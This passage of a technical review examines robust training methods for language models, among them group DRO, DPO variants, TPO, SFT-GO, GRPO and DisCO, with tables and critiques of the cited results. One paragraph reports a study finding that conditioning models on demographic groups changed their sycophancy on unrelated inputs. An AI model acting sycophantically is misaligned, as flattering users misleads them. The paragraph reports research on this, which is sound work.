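| Method | 0.6B model, clean | 0.6B model, corrupted | 8B model, clean | 8B model, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 0.298 | 0.036 | 0.316 | 0.039 |
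| KLDPO on pairs | 0.277 | 0.031 | 0.331 | −0.016 |
| Ranking loss, not robust | 0.288 | 0.119 | 0.362 | 0.103 |
| Ranking loss, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.347 | 0.146 |
| Ranking loss, $\rho=0.10$ | 0.284 | 0.116 | 0.340 | 0.076 |

Most of the protection comes from using whole rankings, which still contain correct comparisons among the other answers. The robust term helps a little at $\rho=0.05$ and hurts slightly at 0.10, so its useful range is narrow. On the larger model, KLDPO starts ahead of DPO and ends behind it. This is the most direct evidence of the risk in emphasising hard pairs, though the difference on the smaller model is negligible.

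The robust term also helped when the model generated its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. With four answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answer to the dataset's preferred one 28.9% of the time at $\rho=0.05$ and 23.8% without the robust term. With two answers, the figures were 27.7% and 25.0%, so using four answers instead of two helped only with the robust term.

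### Bad data now and different users later

A developer may face both errors in the training data and a change in users after release. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a method should treat these as separate stages. Contamination turns the clean distribution into the one the training data is drawn from. The later shift starts from the clean distribution, so an ambiguity set centred on the contaminated data has the wrong centre.

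Two checks have been proposed for any method that handles both outliers and later distribution shift. With no shift, it should reduce to outlier-robust learning, and with no outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO. One earlier approach fails the first check because it puts both problems into a single ambiguity set. As the allowed shift goes to zero, its worst case concentrates on the examples with the largest losses. If the assumed contamination is 5%, it drops the easiest 5% of the data and keeps every outlier.

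DORO, a method from 2021, does the steps in a better order. It first looks for the share of the data whose removal makes the worst-case loss as small as possible, then applies the adversary to the rest. Suppose five pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 4.0. With KL weights at $\tau=1$, the last pair gets 90% of the weight. If the developer first discards one pair in five, the last pair is removed and the pair with a loss of 1.0 gets 43%. The method can thus discount extreme losses and emphasise moderate ones. But the discarded pair might be the only one from a rare kind of user, and DORO does not check for this. Li and colleagues add that its algorithm is not guaranteed to find the right examples to discard.

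Li and colleagues' own method has a guarantee for models simpler than neural networks. For a loss such as logistic regression on fixed features, a Wasserstein adversary that changes the features has the same effect as a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The objective then becomes this penalty plus an average loss over clean data, but the developer has only contaminated data. Li and colleagues therefore replace the averages in the training steps with robust estimates, which limit the effect of a small share of bad examples. If an attacker corrupts a share $\epsilon$ of the data, the error in the final objective is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, so reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound. DPO fits this setting only in a simplified model where log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features.

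Jian and Yang's TPO combines the two aims in language models by giving more weight to badly served groups while penalising overconfidence in individual labels. This is attractive because random errors largely average out over hundreds of pairs, so a group's average loss is more informative than the loss on one pair. The results don't yet show that this combination accounts for TPO's improvement over DPO. With all their shifts applied to Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-group accuracy was 76.4% with DPO and 76.1% with either the group or the label component alone. It was 79.7% with only the component that perturbs prompts, and 79.9% with all three.

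Averaging over groups also fails when some groups have noisier labels. If 30% of a group's labels are random errors on otherwise clear choices, the lowest average DPO loss any model can reach on that group is 0.61, compared with 0.20 for a group with 5% errors. Weighting by loss would keep giving the noisier group more weight after the model had learned all it could from that group's labels.

### What could tell a rare preference from an error?

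The most useful extra information is a second judgement from the same person. Suppose 5% of labellers hold a minority view and everyone slips 5% of the time, independently on each judgement. A single minority label is equally likely to be a real preference or a slip. If the labeller gives the same answer when asked again, the chance that the preference is real rises to 95%.

Votes from different people are less informative, because a 60–40 split may mean that the question is hard or that two groups want different things. An average vote like DPO-PRO's soft label doesn't distinguish these cases. Records of who gave each label would help, because real minority preferences should recur across one person's labels on related prompts, while mistakes should be scattered. A developer could test this by predicting a labeller's held-out choices from that person's other choices.

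Another limit of repeated votes is that they can settle on a wrong answer, as Wang, Wang and colleagues show for models that train on their own answers. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, samples 32 answers to a problem, treats the most common result as correct, and discounts hard pairs more strongly when agreement is low. With Qwen2.5-3B, varying the discount this way raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on a set of 83 competition problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on a set of 500. But agreement indicates only whether the vote would come out the same way again. When there are two possible results, adding votes makes the majority almost certainly correct if the model is right 60% of the time, but almost certainly wrong if it is right 40% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting a wrong majority generally requires outside supervision, such as a reference answer.

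Many preference datasets have only one label per pair because human labels are expensive. Both weightings act mainly on the pairs with the highest losses, so a developer could ask the original labellers to label a few hundred of those again rather than relabel the whole dataset. If most of the labels change, discounting is the better choice. If most stay the same, the model has been getting real preferences wrong, which is a reason to emphasise those pairs.

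## Can one model be trained to serve its worst-served group?

Collecting second labels costs money, but many datasets already record which country, topic or task each example comes from. Group methods use this information to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. In classification, they have raised the worst group's accuracy by more than ten points. The gains in preference training have been smaller so far, and often only a small part of them comes from the group weights.

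A model's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on one group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a classifier for online comments that is right 92.6% of the time overall, but only 69.2% of the time on harmless comments that mention Black people.

### Group DRO and its weight update

The standard method is group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed for large neural networks. The developer divides the training data into $K$ known groups. The adversary may mix the groups in any proportions $q$ but can't change the data within a group:

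$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_{g=1}^K q_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The adversary has no radius here and may put all its weight on one group, but it can't single out a few odd examples, as a KL adversary over individual pairs can.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight for each group and alternate between two steps:

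1. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
2. Update the model with a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Take two groups, A and B, with equal starting weights and $\eta=1$. Suppose their losses in round 1 are 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B, and training with the new weights changes them to 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Loss of A | Loss of B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
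|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Round 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

In round 1 the multipliers are $e^{0.4}=1.49$ and $e^{1.2}=3.32$. B's weight rises again in round 2, even though its loss has fallen, because its loss is still higher than A's. The ratio of the weights depends on the accumulated difference in losses, which is $0.8+0.4=1.2$ here, so the ratio is $e^{1.2}=3.3$. B's weight starts to fall only when A's loss exceeds B's.

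The update adds less than 5% to the running time. Sampling every group equally often, without adjusting the weights, is simpler. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on Waterbirds, bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species; CelebA, celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men; and MultiNLI, sentence pairs in which words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on the worst group.

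| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

On the photographs, equal sampling achieves most of the gain. Adaptive weights matter most on MultiNLI, where equal sampling overemphasises the rare groups and does worse than ordinary training.

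### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their loss is

$$\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,y^+,y^-)\sim D_g}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x_g)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x_g)}\right)\right],$$

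where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$ and the prompt $x_g$ includes the group's name.

One model can serve groups with conflicting preferences much better if the prompt names the user's group. Suppose 80% of users prefer one answer to a prompt, 20% prefer the other, and the prompt doesn't identify the group. Minimizing the average loss produces a model with an 80% preference for the majority's answer, which gives the two groups losses of 0.22 and 1.61. Minimizing the worst group's loss produces a 50% preference and a loss of 0.69 for both. The losses are then equal, but the model has no preference between the answers, which suits neither group. If the prompt names the group, the model can give each group the answer it wants, and the groups compete only for the model's capacity and training time.

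In a related result, Ramesh and colleagues prove that optimizing for the worst-served group in the reinforcement learning problem behind DPO does not change the solution, because the best unrestricted model already gives each group its own best answers. They therefore optimize for that group when fitting the preference data with DPO.

The algorithm draws pairs from the whole dataset, so a large group comes up more often than a small one. To compensate, it multiplies each loss and gradient by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. It then makes the same two updates as group DRO. A group with 1% of the data comes up about once in a hundred steps, with a multiplier of 100, so its effect on training is infrequent but large.

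The guarantee covers log-linear policies, which in practice means training only a model's last layer. The problem is then convex in the parameters and linear in the group weights, so it has a Nash equilibrium, where neither the model nor the adversary can improve its outcome by changing alone. After $T$ steps, the averaged parameters have a worst-group training loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the minimum. The bound requires a number of steps proportional to $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. Sampling each group equally often would replace this factor with the number of groups, but Ramesh and colleagues found their version more numerically stable.

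For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They compared IPO with a group robust version of it over five seeds. IPO is a variant of DPO whose squared loss pulls the gap between the preferred and rejected answers towards a fixed target.

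The robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst-served country, and smaller differences between countries. The results appear only as charts. Judging by their scales, the worst country's accuracy was roughly 70% to 75% under both methods, so the gain was a few points at most. A tenth of the questions were held out for testing, which leaves about 57 for Egypt and gives its accuracy a standard error of about six points.

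The two worst-served countries weren't the ones with the least data. If the numbering in the charts follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, they were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most questions. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model was weak on these groups from the start. Equal sampling would not have helped Japan, so weights based on loss have a real advantage here over weights based on size.

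For the cost to the average, the evidence comes from simulations with two groups. Ramesh and colleagues mix the two aims with a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g,$$

where the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights. As they raised $\chi$, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. In other simulations, where the groups differed in size but not in difficulty, the robust method was little or no better than fixed weights. In some runs the robust version of IPO had the lowest worst-group loss on the validation data but chose actions with a lower true reward than plain IPO did, which Ramesh and colleagues put down to overfitting.

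### Labels, prompts and groups together

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, guards against shifts in labels, prompts and group shares at once. Each training step has three stages:

1. Move each prompt's embedding a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, leaving both answers as they are.
2. Compute each group's loss, including the penalty for possible label changes, and raise the weights of groups with high losses. If the new weights are too far from the training shares in total variation, move them back to the edge of the permitted set.
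3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Like conservative DPO, TPO penalises wide margins, so the preference margin $m$ has a finite target instead of growing without bound. If the adversary may flip a share $\rho$ of the labels, the slope of the loss at a positive margin is $\rho-1/(1+e^m)$, which is zero at

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

At this margin the model's implied preference equals $1-\rho$. The target is 4.6 for $\rho=0.01$ and zero once $\rho$ reaches 0.5.

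The target may be too far away to affect a short training run. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 4.6 means that the odds of the preferred answer have risen by a factor of $e^{46}$. The target also limits only the gap between the two answers, so the preferred answer can still lose probability.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on short emotional texts, which they divided into six groups by clustering the model's embeddings of prompts and answers. The largest group made up 40% of the training data and the smallest 3%. The table gives preference accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, first with these shares and then with six equal groups.

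| Training | Average, same shares | Worst group, same shares | Average, equal groups | Worst group, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Group weights only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| Label penalty only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 77.98 |
| Prompt changes only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 80.43 |
| All three | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |

When group shares change, group weights alone, which are equivalent to the method of Ramesh and colleagues, add only 0.6 points to the worst group's accuracy. Training for prompt changes adds 4.3 points, even though the prompts did not change.

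Part of the reason may be how Jian and Yang set up the group weights. They chose settings by average accuracy on validation data, which barely rises when a small group does better. The test used equal groups, a total-variation distance of 0.32 from the training shares, but the largest group radius they tried was 0.2, so the adversary could never reach the test mixture.

The worst-group figures are also noisy. Changing group sizes shouldn't change the accuracy within any group, so the two worst-group columns should match. For full TPO they differ by 3.5 points, more than many of the differences between methods.

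In a broader test, Jian and Yang trained Llama models on UltraFeedback prompts, using the dataset's categories as groups. TPO's clearest gain was in instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model scored between 77.5% and 79.6%, depending on the label radius, compared with 75.4% for DPO. Most other scores changed by less than a point.

DPO scored 19.5% on mathematics in Jian and Yang's experiments, compared with 3% for a model of the same size in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Jian and Yang used $\beta=0.1$ and a single epoch, while Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ and trained for longer. The training data also differed, but the comparison supports the suspicion that KLDPO's large lead over DPO came partly from unfavourable settings for DPO.

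### Groups of tokens and groups of tasks

The groups don't have to be people. Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, divide the tokens of each answer into important and unimportant ones and mix the ordinary SFT loss with the worse of the two group losses:

$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\max(L_{\text{important}},L_{\text{unimportant}}).$$

They typically start with $\lambda=0.9$. The motivation is that ordinary SFT left a higher loss on words such as "neurons" (0.72) than on words such as "is" (0.59). In the best-performing version, LLMLingua-2, a small model built to shorten prompts, selects the important tokens. The table gives averages over five seeds and seven benchmarks, one of which was tested in two ways.

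| Model and training data | SFT | SFT-GO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, LIMA (1,030 examples) | 40.55 | 41.95 |
| Llama 8B, LIMA | 45.12 | 47.33 |
| Llama 3B, Alpaca (about 52,000 examples) | 43.96 | 44.89 |
| Llama 8B, Alpaca | 50.02 | 51.21 |

These gains of 0.9 to 2.2 points are larger than the variation between seeds, but they are uneven. For the 8B model trained on Alpaca, TruthfulQA accounts for more than three-quarters of the gain.

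It is less clear that the worst-case objective causes these gains. Another version treats a token as important if it is frequent in its text but rare elsewhere. The loss on important tokens soon falls below the loss on the rest, so the maximum selects the unimportant tokens and training becomes much like ordinary SFT, as Kim, Thakur and colleagues acknowledge. This version still gained 1.3 and 1.8 points on LIMA. Training with fixed weights on the two groups would show how much the adaptive weighting contributes.

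Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval*, treat each dataset as a group. They train retrieval models, which find documents that answer a query, with a contrastive loss on 25 datasets. Each batch in such training normally comes from one dataset so that the negatives are comparable, but group DRO has to compare datasets. They therefore first learn a weight for each dataset using a separate model with 0.5 billion parameters, then use these weights as sampling rates to train six models with up to 8 billion parameters.

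Sampling datasets at the learned rates instead of equally raised the average score by 2.4 points on MIRACL, a search benchmark in 18 languages, and by 3.2 points on MKQA, which has questions in 25 languages. The gain on 15 English datasets was only 0.4 points. Dropping the 30% of datasets with the lowest weights worked about as well. Much of the improvement probably comes from more multilingual data, since the algorithm gave one of the highest weights to MIRACL's own training set. A developer could have tried that change by hand, but the algorithm made it without anyone choosing the languages.

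### Missing labels, small groups and unavoidable loss

Someone has to define the groups before training. *A-IPO* (2025) raises this objection to a related method, whose performance depends heavily on dividing people accurately. Even a correct division can be too coarse. In the survey experiment, each country's preferred answer is its most popular option, so training does not protect a Nigerian who disagrees with most Nigerians.

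Rough groups can be enough, since Sagawa and colleagues report high worst-group accuracy with imperfectly specified groups. Clustering is another way to find groups, but clusters of similar texts are mostly topics, so two people who want opposite answers to the same question may well end up in the same cluster. Liu, Chen and colleagues use no group labels on the training data.

A small group can have the highest average loss by chance. If the loss varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.07. With ten such groups, all equally well served, the highest of the ten averages will typically be about 0.11 above the true value, and training will emphasise that group even though it is no worse served than the others. The error bound for TPO likewise depends on the size of the smallest group, not of the whole dataset.

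A related problem is that a model overfits small groups more, so it does worse on them than its training loss suggests. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. In one comparison on Waterbirds, the best value was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 examples) and would add 0.03 for a group of 4,000. The correction raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. It does not reduce the noise, however, and because it gives small groups still more weight, a few mislabelled examples in one could do more damage.

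Noisy labels, disagreement among a group's members or an inherently uncertain task can keep the group's loss high however the model is trained. Ma and colleagues found that after 1,000 steps a model's loss was 3.93 on a dataset of Yahoo Answers questions, 1.33 on a web search dataset and 0.69 on a Chinese dataset. A plain worst-group rule would therefore keep favouring Yahoo Answers.

Their remedy is to divide each group's loss by the loss of a reference model trained with equal sampling. They compared this with two other measures, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

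| How the weights measure loss | MIRACL | English datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, no weights | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| Raw loss | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Loss minus reference loss | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Loss divided by reference loss | 49.1 | 48.3 |

Division works best, though using the raw loss does less harm than the threefold difference in scale would suggest. Division relies on the reference model being good for every group. If the reference model serves a group badly for an avoidable reason, such as too little data, division treats that failure as the group's natural difficulty.

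### Do short fine-tuning runs avoid the need for regularisation?

Reweighting groups has little effect once a model fits all its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they trained networks to convergence. The group weights became effective again when they stopped training much earlier. Each table cell gives the worst group's training accuracy, then its test accuracy.

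| Dataset | Ordinary, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

At convergence, group DRO gained almost nothing on two of the three datasets. Waterbirds was the exception, which Sagawa and colleagues' summary of the result omits. Early stopping without group DRO didn't help the worst group either, and on the photographs it made that group's results much worse. Combined with group DRO, a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights worked as well as early stopping on the photographs, but it didn't help BERT, the language model trained on MultiNLI.

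In later work, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that larger models do better on the worst group when majority-group examples are discarded, but not when minority-group examples are upweighted. Discarding data is wasteful when good answers are expensive to collect.

Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, which avoids most of this problem. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each example before training on it, so the losses that set the group weights are unbiased estimates of performance on new data from each group. The MultiNLI result is the closest test, because BERT is pretrained and early stopping limited training to a few epochs. The worst group gained 11.7 points.

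The protection weakens with each further pass over the data, and it weakens fastest for small groups if the developer raises their weight by sampling them more often. MIRACL's training set has about 32,000 examples and the Yahoo Answers set has 1.2 million, so if both sets are sampled at the same rate, each MIRACL example appears about 37 times as often as each Yahoo Answers example. Multiplying a small group's loss instead avoids the repetition, but Ma and colleagues found that this raised the MIRACL score by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.3 for changing the sampling rates. A developer can check for the problem by comparing each group's loss on held-out data with the loss that sets the weights.

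### Is the worst group's loss the right thing to minimise?

Minimising the worst group's loss is one rule of fairness among several, and it can greatly increase other groups' losses for a small gain to the worst-served group. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 on a group with 95% of users and 0.80 on the other 5%, while a second model has a loss of 0.75 on both. The worst-group rule selects the second model, which lowers the small group's loss by 0.05 but raises the large group's by 0.45. The first model has the lower average loss, whether the average weights all users equally or the two groups equally. Under the mixed objective of Ramesh and colleagues with equal $\mu_g$, the second model is better only if $\chi$ is above 0.8.

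Other proposals change what counts as serving a group. Dividing each group's loss by a reference loss compares the result with what a model could achieve for that group, so a group doesn't get priority just because its task is hard. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses distortion, a measure from voting theory of the welfare lost when a decision rule is based only on comparisons and not on how much people care. *MixDPO* (2026) has no worst-group rule, but it also accounts for how much people care, by letting the strength of preferences vary across comparisons and learning its distribution.

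Giving each group its own answers also has a drawback. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines models conditioned on a demographic group to represent its opinions. Conditioning improved the match with the target group's opinions by different amounts for different groups, and it also changed the models' sycophancy on unrelated inputs in ways that depended on the group. A developer who tracks only each group's preference loss would miss the change in sycophancy.

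## Do robust discriminative losses help when answers can be checked automatically?

A program can check answers to mathematics and coding problems, which removes most of the label noise found in preference training. Discriminative losses do well in this setting. The main method, DisCO (discriminative constrained optimisation), beats the usual reinforcement learning algorithm by three to eight points on mathematical benchmarks. But its robust term barely changes the weights at the published temperatures, so that term can account for very little of the gain.

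### From checked answers to a training signal

At each step the model writes several answers, often eight, to every question. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The right answers become positives and the wrong ones negatives, so people don't have to compare the answers themselves.

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. It measures how far each answer's reward lies from the average for that question, in standard deviations. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, the rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the two possible values are

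$$\text{right: }\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \text{wrong: }-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

At $p=0.1$, a right answer gets 3 and a wrong one gets −0.33. Right answers make up a share $p$ of the sample, so together they count for $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the wrong answers together count for the same amount. Li, Lin and colleagues, who developed DisCO, use this to rewrite the GRPO objective (leaving out its KL penalty) as

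$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\text{mean score of right answers}-\text{mean score of wrong answers}\big)\Big].$$

GRPO is therefore already a discriminative method with a weight on each question. To score an answer, it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, then averages these ratios over all tokens, with a cap on how much any token can contribute.

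### Does GRPO neglect hard questions?

Li and colleagues object to the weight because it is 0.50 for a question with a 50% success rate but only 0.30 at 10%. They argue that training should not waste the chance to learn from one success in ten tries. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, has a weight of $p(1-p)$.

| Success rate $p$ | GRPO weight | Dr. GRPO weight | Chance that 8 answers include both right and wrong |
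|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 57% |

Dr. GRPO weights questions more unevenly than GRPO in relative terms, because its weight is the square of GRPO's. A question at $p=0.1$ counts for 36% as much as one at $p=0.5$ under Dr. GRPO, compared with 60% under GRPO. Li and colleagues, however, say that Dr. GRPO reduces the imbalance without removing it.

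The last column matters more, because neither GRPO nor DisCO learns from a question when all eight answers are wrong and there is nothing to contrast. When the answers are mixed, the observed success rate lies between 1/8 and 7/8, where GRPO's weight only varies between 0.33 and 0.50. Averaged over random draws of eight answers, a question at $p=0.1$ gets 45% of the weight of one at $p=0.5$ under GRPO, and 57% under DisCO, which removes GRPO's weighting factor. DisCO therefore reduces the bias against hard questions but does not eliminate it, contrary to what Li and colleagues say. Sampling more answers to hard questions would reduce the bias more than removing the factor does.

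Li and colleagues tested the factor by removing it from GRPO while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of questions with only right answers rose faster, and the share with only wrong answers fell faster. But removing the factor also makes the contrast between right and wrong answers two to three times as strong relative to GRPO's KL penalty, so the more even weighting may not be the only cause.

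### One right answer and a hundred wrong ones

Removing the factor leaves an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer. DisCO-b is the version of Li and colleagues' method that uses this average. They point out that such an average can mislead when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Suppose a question has one right answer with a score of 0.5 and 100 wrong ones, of which one scores 0.9 and the other 99 score 0.001. The right answer scores higher than 99 of the 100 wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy (known as AUC) is 0.99, even though the model's top-scoring answer is wrong.

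The remedy is partial AUC, which compares right answers only with the highest-scoring wrong ones. Over the top five wrong answers, the accuracy in this example is 0.8, and over the top one it is zero. DisCO uses a smooth version that comes from DRO. For each right answer $o$, a KL adversary reweights the wrong answers $o'$, which gives the objective

$$\max_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\;\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{o'}\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(o',q)-s_\theta(o,q)}{\tau}\Big).$$

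This objective is the log-sum-exp loss on score gaps with its sign reversed. Li and colleagues try two scores: the average log-probability per token, and the average probability ratio per token, as in GRPO but without the cap. With the log-probability score, the objective matches that of DFT2, the less compute-intensive variant of discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), except that the negatives are checked and the model generates new ones at every step.

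The temperature determines how much weight the loss gives the dangerous wrong answer, which has a score of 0.9. At $\tau=0.1$, that answer gets 99% of the weight. At $\tau=1$, it gets 2.4%, only slightly more than the 1% it would get in a plain average.

The example is also more extreme than DisCO's training data. With eight answers per question, a right answer is compared with at most seven wrong ones. The model being trained writes the answers, so its most common kinds of mistake already appear more often in the sample, and even a plain average pushes hardest against them.

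### Limiting each step

Like DFT2, DisCO leaves the right answer out of the denominator, so its push against wrong answers never fades. Fresh sampling provides one limit, because a mistake that the model no longer makes drops out of the data. Li and colleagues add another by limiting how far the model $\pi_\theta$ may move from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model that wrote the current answers:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le\delta.$$

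They enforce the limit by subtracting $\beta\max(0,\text{KL}-\delta)^2$ from the objective, with $\delta=0.0001$ per token and $\beta=1{,}000$. An ordinary KL penalty always applies, while this one has no effect until the model crosses the limit. Typical steps had a KL divergence of about 0.00002, a fifth of the limit, so the penalty mostly guards against unusually large steps. The limit applies to each step separately, so over 1,000 steps the model can still move far from where it started.

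The usual alternative is clipping, as in GRPO. Once a token's probability has risen by 20% within a step, raising it further doesn't improve GRPO's objective. In Li and colleagues' runs, GRPO's outputs became nearly deterministic early on, which left little variety to learn from. The outputs of DAPO, a GRPO variant that raises the limit to 28%, became too random. DisCO's entropy, a measure of randomness, stayed around 0.22 while its reward kept rising.

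### What DisCO gained

Li and colleagues took three models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers to teach them to reason, and trained them further on about 40,300 math problems. They tested the models on six benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and averaged the results over 16 answers per problem. They limited answers to about 8,000 tokens in both training and testing, except in the first row.

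| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 45.1% | 60.9% | 56.6% |
| None | 37.6% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| DAPO | 47.3% | 57.0% | 52.7% |
| DisCO, ratio score | 52.4% | 62.7% | 57.9% |
| DisCO, log-probability score | 53.3% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

DisCO leads GRPO by up to 7.6 points on the smallest model, 3.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.8 on the Llama model. The two scores give almost the same results, as expected, because their gradients are identical at the start of each step, when every ratio is 1. The gap between the last two rows, at most 0.9 points, is therefore a rough estimate of the noise between runs, and DisCO's lead over GRPO is much larger.

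As the first row shows, the untrained models lose 7 to 10 points when they have to finish within 8,000 tokens, so much of the gain from reinforcement learning here may come from shorter reasoning. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model is allowed long answers, DisCO scores only 1.8 points above it, and GRPO scores below it.

Li and colleagues evaluated each run every 200 steps and reported its best checkpoint, so each score is the best of seven results for the smallest model and the best of five for the others. They describe no separate validation set, so all the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high. This doesn't necessarily favour DisCO, because reporting the best checkpoint also hides any late decline in an unstable method, and the main advantage claimed for DisCO is stability.

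### How much comes from the robust term?

In the paper's charts, DisCO has a higher average than DisCO-b in every setting, and Li and colleagues conclude that focusing on the top wrong answers helps, especially on the AIME problems. But DisCO-b also beats all the GRPO variants they trained. So even if they are right, the robust term adds to a gain that comes mostly from the other changes.

The robust term can hardly have contributed even that much. The experiments with the ratio score used $\tau=1$. A KL divergence of 0.00002 per token means that token probabilities typically change by about 0.6% within a step, and by about 1.4% at the limit, so all scores stay very close to 1. If there are seven wrong answers, equal weighting gives each 14.3%, while one that scores 0.014 above the others gets 14.5%. In the first of the four updates in each step, all scores are exactly 1, so DisCO and DisCO-b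 make the same update.

The log-probability score varies more, but they chose $\tau=10$ for it, so a wrong answer with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token gets only 4% more weight than one at −0.6. Guo and colleagues used the same score with $\tau=0.1$ for DFT2 on mathematics, which would give the first answer 55 times as much weight as the second.

At these settings the adversary can hardly change the weights, so DisCO's lead over DisCO-b probably has another source. It may come from tuning, since Li and colleagues chose DisCO's temperature from four values and DisCO-b has no temperature. They also found that results barely depend on the temperature between 0.5 and 10, as we would expect if the weights are nearly equal over most of that range. Running the log-probability version at $\tau=0.1$, with more answers per question, would be a real test of partial AUC.

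The other changes have better support. Li and colleagues started from DisCO-b on the smallest model and separately restored GRPO's question weight, replaced the KL limit with an ordinary KL penalty, and restored clipping. Each change lowered the average, and restoring clipping lowered it the most.

### Group DRO over prompts

An adversary can also reweight the prompts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues try this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026). For each prompt, they track how often at least one of eight answers is right, and they group the prompts into ten bins by this rate. A prompt changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate has clearly crossed a boundary, so that noise doesn't move it back and forth.

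They developed two methods and tested them separately:

- **Prompt-GDRO** keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin and multiplies the GRPO update for that bin's prompts by $\exp(0.65\,S_b)$, up to a maximum of 15. This resembles the exponential weights of ordinary group DRO, but a moving average forgets old losses instead of accumulating them.
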